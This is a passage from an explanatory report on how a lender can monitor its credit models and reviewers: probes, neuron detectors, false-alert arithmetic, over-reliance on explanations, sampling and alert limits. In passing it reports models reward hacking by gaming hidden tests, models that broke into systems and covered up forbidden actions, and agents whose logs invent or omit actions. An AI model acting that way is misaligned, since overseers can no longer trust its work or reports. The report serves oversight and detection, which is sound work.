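Autoencoders take too much computation for routine use on whole files. Describing a single layer's activations across a file of 10,000 fragments would take about five million fragments of text. Training an autoencoder for a mid-sized open model took 16 high-end processors a day and a half, not counting the first stage of training, on summaries. A validator would more likely run one on a few fragments of a puzzling file, such as the last words before a surprising refusal, and then test whatever the description suggests.

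### Single neurons as detectors

Developers can also examine individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Neurons are already part of the model, so this method doesn't require the labelled examples that probes need or the large amount of computation used to train autoencoders. When a neuron is strongly active, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations that later layers use. If a neuron is strongly active only when a text is about religion, developers can use it to detect such texts.

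Researchers long considered interpreting individual neurons hopeless because many neurons respond to several unrelated subjects. Three studies from November 2026 suggest it is more promising. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore reasonable to try first when there are no labelled examples yet.

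In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron added the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The automatic description of what activates this neuron did not mention John. A lender that used this neuron to detect religion, because it responds to the Gospel, would also get alerts about the software.

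Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in an open model from the Qwen family. A second model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Model B's files would be a harder test. Passages about donations to a mosque are easy to tell apart from random text, but a validator would need to know whether a neuron described as firing on them also fires on donations to a children's hospital.

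### Probes for reward hacking

In September 2026 Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, applied probes to reward hacking, which means gaming a task's grading instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models did this in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. The term covers more than deliberate sabotage, since the examples range from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a memorized solution. Model B might learn a similar behavior if its developers rewarded recommendations whose rationales passed an automatic check.

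To find the signal, the researchers wrote simple artificial code samples, averaged the activations separately for those with and without hacking, and took the difference between the two averages. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated the signal strongly, and found one about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This is good evidence that the signal represents gaming a measure in general rather than a quirk of the artificial code. The probes also caught hacks that language models reading the chain of thought had missed.

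These benchmarks favour a detector because at least half of the runs contained what it was built to detect. Even a probe with many false alarms would be right most of the time. A lender, however, would mostly run its probe on sound decisions.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the lender handles 100,000 applications a year and Model B relies on a forbidden consideration in 1 of every 1,000. A probe catches 90% of these faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones.

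| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are real, or about 8%. In general, if r is the share of decisions that are faulty, d the share of those that the probe catches and f its false alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

If half of all decisions were faulty, as in Goodfire's benchmarks, 99% of the same probe's alerts would be correct. The accuracy of a vendor's alerts in a test is therefore of little use to the lender unless faults are about as common in the test as in the lender's own files.

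The probe is still useful. By checking the 1,089 flagged files, the lender finds 90 faulty decisions. It would expect to find one in the same number of files picked at random. But the lender cannot treat an alert as proof that a decision was faulty, and it certainly shouldn't reverse a decision because of an alert alone.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more faults. Catching every fault at the same false alarm rate would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8% to 9%, while cutting that rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 47%. Such a low rate is hard to confirm, though. If a probe raises no alarm on 300 sound files, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. The lender would need about 3,000 files with no alarms to rule out a rate above 0.1%, and it would have to know that all of them were sound.

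A second check can also remove false alarms. Suppose another language model reads every flagged file, confirms 90% of the real faults and clears 95% of the false alarms. That leaves 81 real alerts and about 50 false ones, so 62% are real. This assumes the second model can detect the fault. If it reads only the rationale, and the rationale omits religion, it will clear the cases the probe was meant to catch. It should receive a pair of files, one with the donations and one without.

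OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents in stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes as the first stage, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, a response by people. Probes suit the first stage because they use little enough compute to run on everything.

### Who can read the activations

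The lender rents Model B and receives only text, so it cannot use any of these tools by itself. An organization that runs an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, can read all the activations on its own computers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished autoencoders for several open models. Goodfire's probes and the neuron detectors also work on open models.

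If the lender feeds its files to an open model and reads that model's activations, it will learn how the open model processes the files, which may be quite different from how Model B does. Reading the open model's activations instead of Model B's makes sense only if the lender is prepared to let the open model make the recommendations.

Otherwise the lender depends on the vendor, which could run a probe and return a score with each recommendation. The lender should then ask what labels the vendor used and how often the probe raises false alarms on loan files. It can test the scores by submitting files from its paired test, including those where removing the donations changed the recommendation. It should repeat that test after every update, because a new model may store the same information in different activations. The probe's old weights would then detect something else or nothing.

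### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not write about and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

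Part of the reason is that investigators want to know what led models to break into real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions. Tools that turn activations into text have also progressed faster than the attempt at a complete account, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. But Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

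Unlike Anthropic, a lender has neither full access to its models nor a specialist team. If a vendor offers a readout of Model B's activations, the lender should use it to choose which files to alter and rerun, then judge from the results of those runs whether the model has breached the standard.

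## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A case reviewer at the lender still decides on each loan, and many organizations rely on this person to catch their models' mistakes. Experiments on people mostly suggest that explanations make reviewers agree with a model more often, including when it is wrong, although many organizations expect explanations to make mistakes easier to catch.

### Understanding, trust, agreement and catching errors

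An explanation can affect a reviewer in four ways, and researchers measure each one differently.

| Effect | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Understanding the model | They ask the reviewer to predict what the model will recommend in new cases |
| Trusting it | They ask the reviewer how far they trust it |
| Agreeing with it | They count the share of all recommendations that the reviewer accepts |
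| Catching its errors | They count the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides |

An explanation can change people's understanding, trust or behaviour without changing all three. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP attributions into short stories. The stories tended to improve people's understanding of the model a great deal, but people agreed with its decisions no more often than before. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people's reported trust did not match how much they relied on the system.

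A survey of the lender's staff would therefore reveal little about over-reliance, which means accepting a model's recommendation when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence justifies.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose Model B makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. The reviewer can only approve or decline, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

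| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 | 78 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82 |

With explanations, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but the reviewer catches 4 errors instead of 10. Accuracy improves only because the reviewer overrides fewer correct recommendations. Accuracy is also a poor sign of whether the reviewer is checking anything, since someone who accepted all 100 recommendations unread would make 80 correct decisions, as many as the reviewer without explanations.

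The accuracy of the final decisions is

accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·c

where s is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right ones that the reviewer accepts and c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches. In the example, explanations raise a from 0.875 to 0.975 and lower c from 0.50 to 0.20. Now suppose Model B deteriorates until only 60% of its recommendations are right, and the reviewer's habits stay the same. Accuracy is then 72.5% without explanations and 66.5% with them. The two are equal when 75% of the recommendations are right. A lender that tested the explanations while the model was working well would adopt them, and they would do the most damage after the model got worse, when the lender most needed its reviewers to catch errors.

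The two kinds of mistake also differ in cost. With explanations, the reviewer makes 8 fewer needless overrides but misses 6 more errors, so the lender loses overall if a missed error costs more than 8/6, or about 1.3, times as much as a needless override. A missed bad loan usually costs far more than that. The lender should therefore measure a and c separately. It can calculate c only for cases where it knows the right answer. Those answers are easy to get in an experiment but slow to emerge in lending, unless the lender plants test cases.

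### The MIT Solve field experiment

MIT Solve runs competitions for ventures that address social problems. Its staff and outside volunteers screen the entries, and in 2024 researchers used this stage for an experiment that resembles the case reviewer's job. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. They worked under three conditions:

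- Some decided without any AI.
- Some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal.
- Some saw the recommendation together with written reasons.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study, last updated in 2026, in which GPT-4's recommendations improved evaluators' decisions when given without reasons. Recommendations with reasons did not improve decisions, although evaluators followed them more. The reasons had the most influence when GPT-4 recommended rejection, and they led evaluators to reject more proposals that a panel of experts would have kept. Evaluators who read reasons also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules a flawed recommendation.

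Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company's summary of the same version, reports that evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendations, with or without reasons, and 54% of the time when they worked alone. The difference of about 21 percentage points means the advice changed at least a fifth of the decisions. Since the reasons barely changed overall agreement, they seem to have affected which recommendations people followed more than how many.

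The study's conclusions changed between versions. In the 2025 version, AI recommendations helped people whether or not they came with reasons, and the reasons added no further benefit. In the latest version, only recommendations without reasons helped. The evidence is therefore stronger that the reasons brought no improvement than that they cancelled the benefit of the advice. The right answers were also the judgments of four experts, and nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer wrong recommendations, but it would also write more convincing reasons for them.

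*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the experiment by the same team, separates factual criteria from matters of judgement. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, giving written reasons made no significant difference to whether evaluators followed it. On matters of judgement, evaluators followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The team also tracked mouse clicks and found that evaluators who clicked more while considering a rejection on factual grounds overrode it more often, particularly when GPT-4 had given reasons. The clicking may not have caused the overrides, since people who already doubted a recommendation would have looked harder at it. But the pattern suggests that reasons are most likely to mislead when a reviewer has nothing to check them against. At the lender, a rationale based on a missed payment is therefore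 less likely to mislead than one based on a judgement that the applicant's work history is unconvincing.

### Neutral and persuasive wording

The wording of the reasons might be the cause, in which case the lender could tell Model B to write more neutrally. Marusich and colleagues tested this on 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After some practice, each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

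Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often than predictions alone did, so neutral wording does not stop explanations from swaying people. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase agreement with the predictions, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, but they made people take much longer to decide.

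Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, which they had not planned in advance. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. They agreed with predictions more often when they saw explanations, but much of that increase was on wrong predictions. About 30% of the people who saw only predictions were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 31% of those who saw neutral explanations and 23% of those who saw persuasive ones. These differences could easily be due to chance.

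Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. Adding explanations in their study could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct, according to Communications of the ACM. Marusich and colleagues got a similar result with different tasks and a language model's prose, which makes it less likely that the older finding was a quirk of the explanations available at the time. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis, which found that explanations often fail to improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieves.

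Explanations can do harm by leading reviewers to override sound recommendations, as well as by increasing agreement. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each store. The employees accepted recommendations more often from an algorithm they could not interpret than from one they could, and they made better decisions with the uninterpretable one. Employees who thought they understood the readable algorithm were too confident in correcting it. If Model A were an additive model, a case reviewer could make the same mistake by looking at its employment curve and overriding a sound estimate on a hunch.

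A model's estimate of how likely it is to be right may help reviewers more than a written explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports on experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes after reading its fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw its estimate. However, in an August 2026 revision of the researchers' paper, the differences between the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers also dropped the word "persuasion" from the paper and now conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

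Marusich and colleagues found in 2024 that people made better decisions when they saw information about a model's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction. The lender can easily try this with Model A, which already produces a probability. Model B would have to estimate its own reliability, and the lender should check those estimates against known cases before showing them to anyone.

### Language models as reviewers

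In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with a prose account of the SHAP attributions. Such accounts had scored highly for plausibility and coherence in earlier work. Because the judges were language models, the results do not show how people behave. They are more relevant to a lender that has a language model read Model B's rationales.

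The prose explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, although they raised the judges' stated confidence. A control with placebo text indicated that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. When the inputs were unlike the training data, judges who had read the explanations flagged fewer unreliable forecasts. The lender would face the same danger if Model B produced a sensible rationale for a poorly supported recommendation about a new kind of applicant.

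One task was a poor test of the prose, however. The judges had to say whether a forecast was wrong by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more. They were right 41.7% of the time with the attributions and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the prose. Always answering 5–15% would have been right 48% of the time, because 29 of the 60 forecasts fell in that band. Judges that do worse than a fixed guess are unlikely to benefit from any explanation, so the result doesn't show whether a more capable reviewer would.

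### Beginners and experts

An experienced case reviewer may be harder to mislead than a new one. Orson Xu and colleagues tested this in medicine by asking primary care doctors and people without medical training to identify skin diseases from photographs. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that AI advice generally made both groups more accurate, but that the untrained people improved mostly by deferring to it. The untrained people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

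DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives figures for the same study. When the AI was wrong, the untrained participants' accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw an explanation. When the AI was right, explanations helped these participants more than the answer alone did. Both effects are what one would expect if explanations simply made participants agree with the AI more often.

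The doctors resisted wrong advice much better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the answer alone and by 17.7% with an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. With explanations, their confidence better matched whether they were right. That could be useful at the lender if reviewers passed files they were unsure about to a colleague.

Expertise offered no such protection at MIT Solve, where the early analysis found that the AI affected experts and other evaluators alike. This is probably because the doctors could check an explanation against a photograph and years of practice, while the evaluators were often judging the promise of an untested idea. Similarly, an experienced reviewer at the lender is probably better than a beginner at noticing when Model B misreads a payslip, but may be no better at noticing when it misjudges whether a new business will survive.

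### Reviewers who would rather not see the reasons

Experiments usually show people the explanation, but at work people may have to open it themselves. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and could choose what to look at. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part online. They saw pairs of real requests for $10,000 loans from people without jobs. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation about which loan to fund, or override it and approve both.

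Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it had penalized borrowers for being female or not white. Chan describes the AI's recommendation as the one that maximized profit, so anyone who scored participants only by repayment would count these overrides as mistakes. But under a standard that forbids the use of race or sex, they are what the lender wants. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that reviewers will enforce a reasoning standard. However, it depends on the explanation mentioning the forbidden reason, and Model B's rationales usually left out the applicant's area.

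Explanations also help only if reviewers are willing to look at them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see its explanations. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the ratings and less likely to look at the explanations, especially if they had been told that the explanations might mention race and gender. When the experiment drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people on neutral pay.

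The gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so laziness does not explain it. People with money at stake apparently avoided learning something that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable. A lender that pays its reviewers or managers by default rates gives them the same motive, so it should not let them decide whether anyone looks at the reasons.

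Chan found a second problem in an experiment without any conflict between profit and fairness. An AI labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, they now had a good reason to disregard the label. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. When Chan guided them through the logic, it rose by 23.7%.

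Case reviewers often have private information of this kind, such as an applicant's explanation over the phone for a missed payment. The lender could show the main reason for each recommendation by default and ask the reviewer whether they know anything that changes its meaning.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes more hopeful findings by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, rather than deferring blindly. To test this, their 2023 paper had a simulated AI propose a way out of a maze. Participants could accept its answer, check the explanation or solve the maze themselves. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. Larger payments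 for correct answers also reduced it.

A simple calculation shows how this might work at the lender. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, L the amount of effort that a reviewer would spend to avoid missing an error, and k the effort of a check that would reveal it. A reviewer who thinks this way checks only if

p × L > k

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and avoiding a missed error is worth an hour's work, the reviewer will spend up to 3 minutes on a check. Rereading the whole file takes 20 minutes, so the reviewer accepts the recommendation without checking it. If the rationale links each claim to the relevant line of a payslip, the check takes 2 minutes and is worth doing. But if the model improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, even the 2-minute check takes too long, and the reviewer over-relies on the model again. The lender would then have to make checks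 even quicker or make avoiding a missed error worth more to reviewers, for example by rewarding them for the errors they find.

Evidence from tasks other than mazes also fits this account. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which explanations improved people's decisions about mushrooms. People can presumably check those explanations against what they see. At MIT Solve, the written reasons influenced evaluators more on matters of judgement, which evaluators could not easily verify.

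Links to payslips make only some errors easy to catch. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the applicant missed a payment in March, but still needs a paired test to find out whether that was the real reason for the refusal.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to make people think before following an AI's advice. In one, people made their own decision, then saw the advice and could change their minds. In others, they had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the reviewers who most need this help may benefit least from it.

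A more recent comparison of remedies gives partial support. In a 2025 study described by Marusich and colleagues, Bo and colleagues had people answer logic questions from the US law school entrance test with help from a language model. Permanent warnings about relying on the model tended to improve how people used it. Other interventions reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. Okoone also suggests recording a reviewer's own view before showing the advice, and reports a proposal by Lane and colleagues to present reasons for and against each option. The MIT Solve experiment tested neither idea.

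If a reviewer handles 40 files a day and deciding independently adds 10 minutes per file, doing so for every file would add nearly seven hours a day. The lender could instead hide Model B's recommendation on a random tenth of the files until the reviewer has decided, which would add 40 minutes a day.

Those files would also show how much the advice influences reviewers. Suppose their independent decisions match Model B's on 70% of the hidden files, but they accept 95% of its recommendations when they can see them. The advice is then changing about a quarter of their decisions. Whether that is good depends on whether the model or the reviewer is right more often when they disagree. A senior colleague could judge a sample of those cases without knowing which decision was the model's.

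### Reviewing one model for months

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but a case reviewer or manager may work with the same models for years. Over that time, they can learn where a model tends to go wrong, which is hard to do in a single session. They can also become bored, get out of practice and stop expecting errors.

Errors are much rarer at work than in experiments. GPT-4o was wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of the cases that Marusich and colleagues drew on, so their participants had good reason to stay alert. People are more likely to overlook something when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading loan files is a different task, but if something similar happens at the lender, reviewers will catch a smaller share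 of errors than the experiments suggest, and that share will fall as the models improve.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the kinds of answer that the AI handled badly. The study recorded participants' impressions and did not measure how many errors they caught. It therefore shows why reviewers might give up on checking everything, but not whether selective checking catches more errors.

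To check selectively, reviewers need to know the model's weaknesses, and they can learn these only if they find out when they were wrong. Marusich and colleagues gave people the right answer after every case, and explanations still did not make them more accurate. A case reviewer gets far less feedback, because loan outcomes become known late or never. The lender could provide faster feedback by having a second person review some files and sharing the results. What reviewers learn about Model B may also become outdated when the vendor replaces the language model.

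Meanwhile, reviewers' skills may decline. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* summarizes an MIT experiment in which 67 people judged over four weeks whether news images and headlines were real or manipulated. With help from an assistant that used GPT-4o and Google search, they were 21% more likely to be right. By the fourth week, their performance without help had fallen by 15.3%. Cramer's *AI’s impact on cognitive ability* presents the study as further evidence that people who let AI think for them become less capable on their own. Four weeks of judging news is limited evidence about loan officers, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found a similar decline at an accounting firm over a longer period. Staff had lost some of their skills after years of using a system that managed fixed assets, and the loss became apparent only when the firm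 stopped using it.

Skill loss would weaken the kind of protection the doctors had, since a reviewer who rarely assesses a file alone gradually becomes more like the untrained participants. It would also distort the lender's measurements. If reviewers' independent decisions begin to match Model B's more often, the reviewers may have improved or may have picked up the model's tendencies. The lender can tell which only by comparing the reviewers' and the model's decisions with the right answers in cases where it knows them.

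None of these experiments tested the business manager's job of reviewing the pattern of a model's reasons across thousands of cases. A manager has some advantages over a case reviewer, including more time per question and the authority to order a paired test instead of relying on an explanation. But the monthly attributions may come with a fluent summary, written by a language model, that attributes the rise in postcode's share to a new branch. The experiments on individual cases give good reason to expect that the manager would find such a summary persuasive whether or not it was true. Before reading the summary, the manager could look at the figures and write down what might have caused the change and which test would settle the question.

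## Running the review in practice

Reviewers tend to accept fluent explanations, so the lender should not build its review around people approving them. In the cycle below, programs test the models directly, people read a set number of cases, and a named person must act on the results.

| Step | Owner | How often | What triggers it early | Owner's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record versions, inputs and explanations | Developer | Every decision | A new version or data source | Hold back a decision that has no record |
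| Set the baseline | Validator | Every new version | A change in the reasoning standard | Refuse to approve the version |
| Run automatic checks | Developer | Weekly for Model B, monthly for Model A | A vendor update | Open an investigation |
| Read sampled cases | Senior case reviewer | 250 files a month | An alert or a cluster of complaints | Reopen a decision |
| Compare with outcomes | Validator | Quarterly | A jump in missed first payments | Demand recalibration |
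| Decide | Business manager | Monthly | A confirmed breach | Continue, restrict or suspend |
| Correct | Developer, with the vendor for Model B | When the manager orders it | A suspension | Change data, inputs, constraints or instructions |
| Validate again | Validator | After each correction, and yearly | A failed correction | Keep the suspension in place |

Someone assigned a step may not be able to carry it out. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own actions (which tiredness reduces) and a motive to do the job properly. At the lender, motive is the most likely to be missing. A business manager whose bonus grows with the number of loans has a reason to wait for another month of data. If the manager has not acted within two working days of a confirmed breach,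 the validator should take the matter to the chief risk officer, who can suspend the model over the manager's objection.

Gaube and colleagues warn that poor arrangements create an illusion of control, because they make people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to prevent it. The power to suspend a model is illusory if the lender can't work without that model. Suspending Model B everywhere could add nearly seven hours of work to each reviewer's day, so the lender would need almost twice as many reviewers. It should prepare smaller steps, such as hiding Model B's recommendation in one district or restoring the previous version of Model A, and test them before it needs them.

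Some checks will be inconclusive, for example because the validator cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. The lender should set a deadline for resolving these cases. If a result is still "unknown" after 30 days, the lender could require the manager to restrict the model's use or explain in writing why no restriction is needed.

### What the lender records

For every decision, the lender should store the version of each model, Model B's instructions, the inputs as the models received them, both outputs, the explanation the reviewer saw, and the reviewer's decision. It should keep the explanation itself because recalculating it later with a different comparison population would give different attributions. The baseline for Model B also includes its answers to the fixed set of 500 loan files and their altered copies.

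If Model B worked as an agent, the lender would need to record more. Vispute and Kadam propose a log in which each case opens with an entry listing the model, the version of its instructions, who authorized the agent, what it may access and which passages it retrieved. The lender could then find every refusal that a faulty version of the instructions had produced. Vispute and Kadam's checking program also scores each case from 0 to 1 for how well the agent's own log matches independent records, with separate figures for actions the agent invented and actions it didn't report. The lender could send low-scoring cases to a person.

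### How many cases to read

Automatic checks can find only the faults that someone has written a test for, so people also need to read some files. Let r be the share of decisions with a fault, and s the chance that a reader notices the fault in a file that has it. The chance of finding at least one instance in n random files is

1 − (1 − r·s)ⁿ

To make this at least 95%, the lender needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r·s)

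For a fault in 1% of decisions, and at 20 minutes per file, the work looks like this.

| Readers notice the fault | Files needed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 299 | 100 |
| 40% of the time | 748 | 249 |
| 2% of the time | 14,978 | 4,993 |

The last row is realistic for some faults. A reader can see that Model B misread a payslip, but can rarely tell from a single file that donations to a mosque caused a refusal. Reading more files is not a practical way to find that kind of fault, so the lender should use paired tests instead.

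The chance of finding a fault also depends on how quickly the lender reads the files. If it reads 748 files over a year and a fault begins in July, only about 374 of them can contain it. If readers notice the fault 40% of the time, the chance of finding it by the end of December is 78%. Reading 250 files a month gives a 95% chance within three months, but takes about 83 hours a month, or half of one person's job.

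A clean sample doesn't rule out a fault. If readers find nothing in 748 files, and they would notice the fault in 40% of the files that have it, the lender can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than 1% of decisions. At 100,000 applications a year, that could still mean several hundred faulty decisions.

### When to add targeted samples

Random samples are inefficient when a fault affects a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants live in the town with the closed factory and half of the decisions about them are faulty, so the fault affects 1% of all decisions. If readers notice the fault in 40% of the files that have it, they would need to read 748 random files, about 15 of them from the town, to have a 95% chance of noticing it at least once. If they read only files from the town, they would need 14.

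Someone has to suspect a problem with the town before the lender can choose files to check for one. The lender should therefore keep reading random files, which can reveal faults that nobody expected. It should add targeted files when it has a reason, such as an alert about one district, a new version of either model, a new kind of applicant, or a group of cases in which reviewers keep overriding the same recommendation.

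The lender should count the two samples separately. If readers find one fault in 250 random files and ten in 50 targeted files, the estimated fault rate for all decisions is 0.4%. Pooling the files would give 3.7%, which mostly reflects which files the lender chose to target.

### Planted cases

The lender can plant faults to measure how often readers notice them. A validator takes old files, adds a known fault to each and mixes them with the ordinary files that readers receive. For example, Model B's rationale might cite a missed payment that the bank statement does not show.

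Suppose readers catch 20 of 50 planted faults, or 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The lender would need about 1,150 random files at the lower rate and about 540 at the higher one. A cautious lender would plan for 1,150 or plant more cases. It should also calculate the rate separately for each type of fault, since readers may catch nearly every wrong income but miss almost every unfair judgement of someone's work history.

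Airport security services have long used a similar method, called threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, shows the screeners afterwards which weapons were inserted, and records how many they caught. People overlook rare things more often, so planting faults also helps readers stay alert by making faults less rare. But readers may then catch a larger share of the planted faults than they would catch of real faults if none were planted.

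Planted cases can also be too easy. Readers will do well on crude, invented faults and still miss real ones, so the best planted cases are based on faults the lender has already found in its own files. Using closed files ensures that no applicant receives a false decision. The lender should tell staff that some cases are planted, and keep these cases out of its drift figures and training data. It should not punish people for individual misses, because readers who fear punishment may start flagging everything. The validator should also include sound files in the test and count false alarms on them.

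### Setting alert limits

People have to investigate each alert, so the lender must choose how many false alerts it can handle. Suppose the developers track the average attribution to each of Model A's four inputs in each of 25 districts, which gives 100 averages a month. The table below compares the limits, assuming that chance variation in the averages follows a normal distribution. The last two columns are for a real change of three standard errors that persists from month to month.

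| Limit | False alarms a year | Caught in the first month | Caught within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 55 | 84% | Over 99% |
| 3 standard errors | 3 | 50% | 88% |

If each investigation takes a day, the wider limit saves about 52 days of work a year, but a real change is more likely to go unnoticed for a month or two. The developers can also set the limit based on the time available. If the team can investigate two false alarms a month, each of the 100 averages can raise a false alarm 2% of the time, which corresponds to a limit of about 2.3 standard errors. Real attributions don't follow the bell curve exactly, and false alarms for correlated inputs tend to occur together, so the developers should check the limits on random splits of old data.

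For Model A, the lender can use the tighter limit to catch changes sooner and still avoid most of the work of investigating them. Whenever an average for postcode crosses two standard errors, a program can substitute postcodes in applications from that district and compare the results with line 3 of the reasoning standard. People need to investigate only if the model breaches that line. If no line of the standard covers a change, someone still has to judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

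Limits should also depend on how much harm a change could do. Sudjianto and Zhang advise validators to identify what could go wrong with a model, choose a way to measure it and set a threshold for acceptable risk. They also recommend checking high-risk models more thoroughly than low-risk ones. The lender would therefore have reason to set a tighter limit on postcode than on income. The manager should approve the limits before the data arrive, and nobody should widen one after an alert without the validator's agreement. Otherwise, a busy team could remove its alerts by changing the limits.

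### Reviewing a vendor's model

A vendor may change Model B without telling the lender. To detect this, the lender can submit its 500 fixed files every week and compare the recommendations with the stored ones. If 2% of recommendations differ by chance between runs of the same version, about 10 will differ in a normal week, and 20 or more will differ in fewer than one week in 200. An alert at 20 would be a good sign that the model had changed, but it would not show how, so the lender would repeat its paired tests.

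European law will give some lenders more leverage. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, and a company that uses a system is its deployer. The lender is both provider and deployer of Model A. It may also be both for Model B, because the lender's developers built the instructions and software around the vendor's language model.

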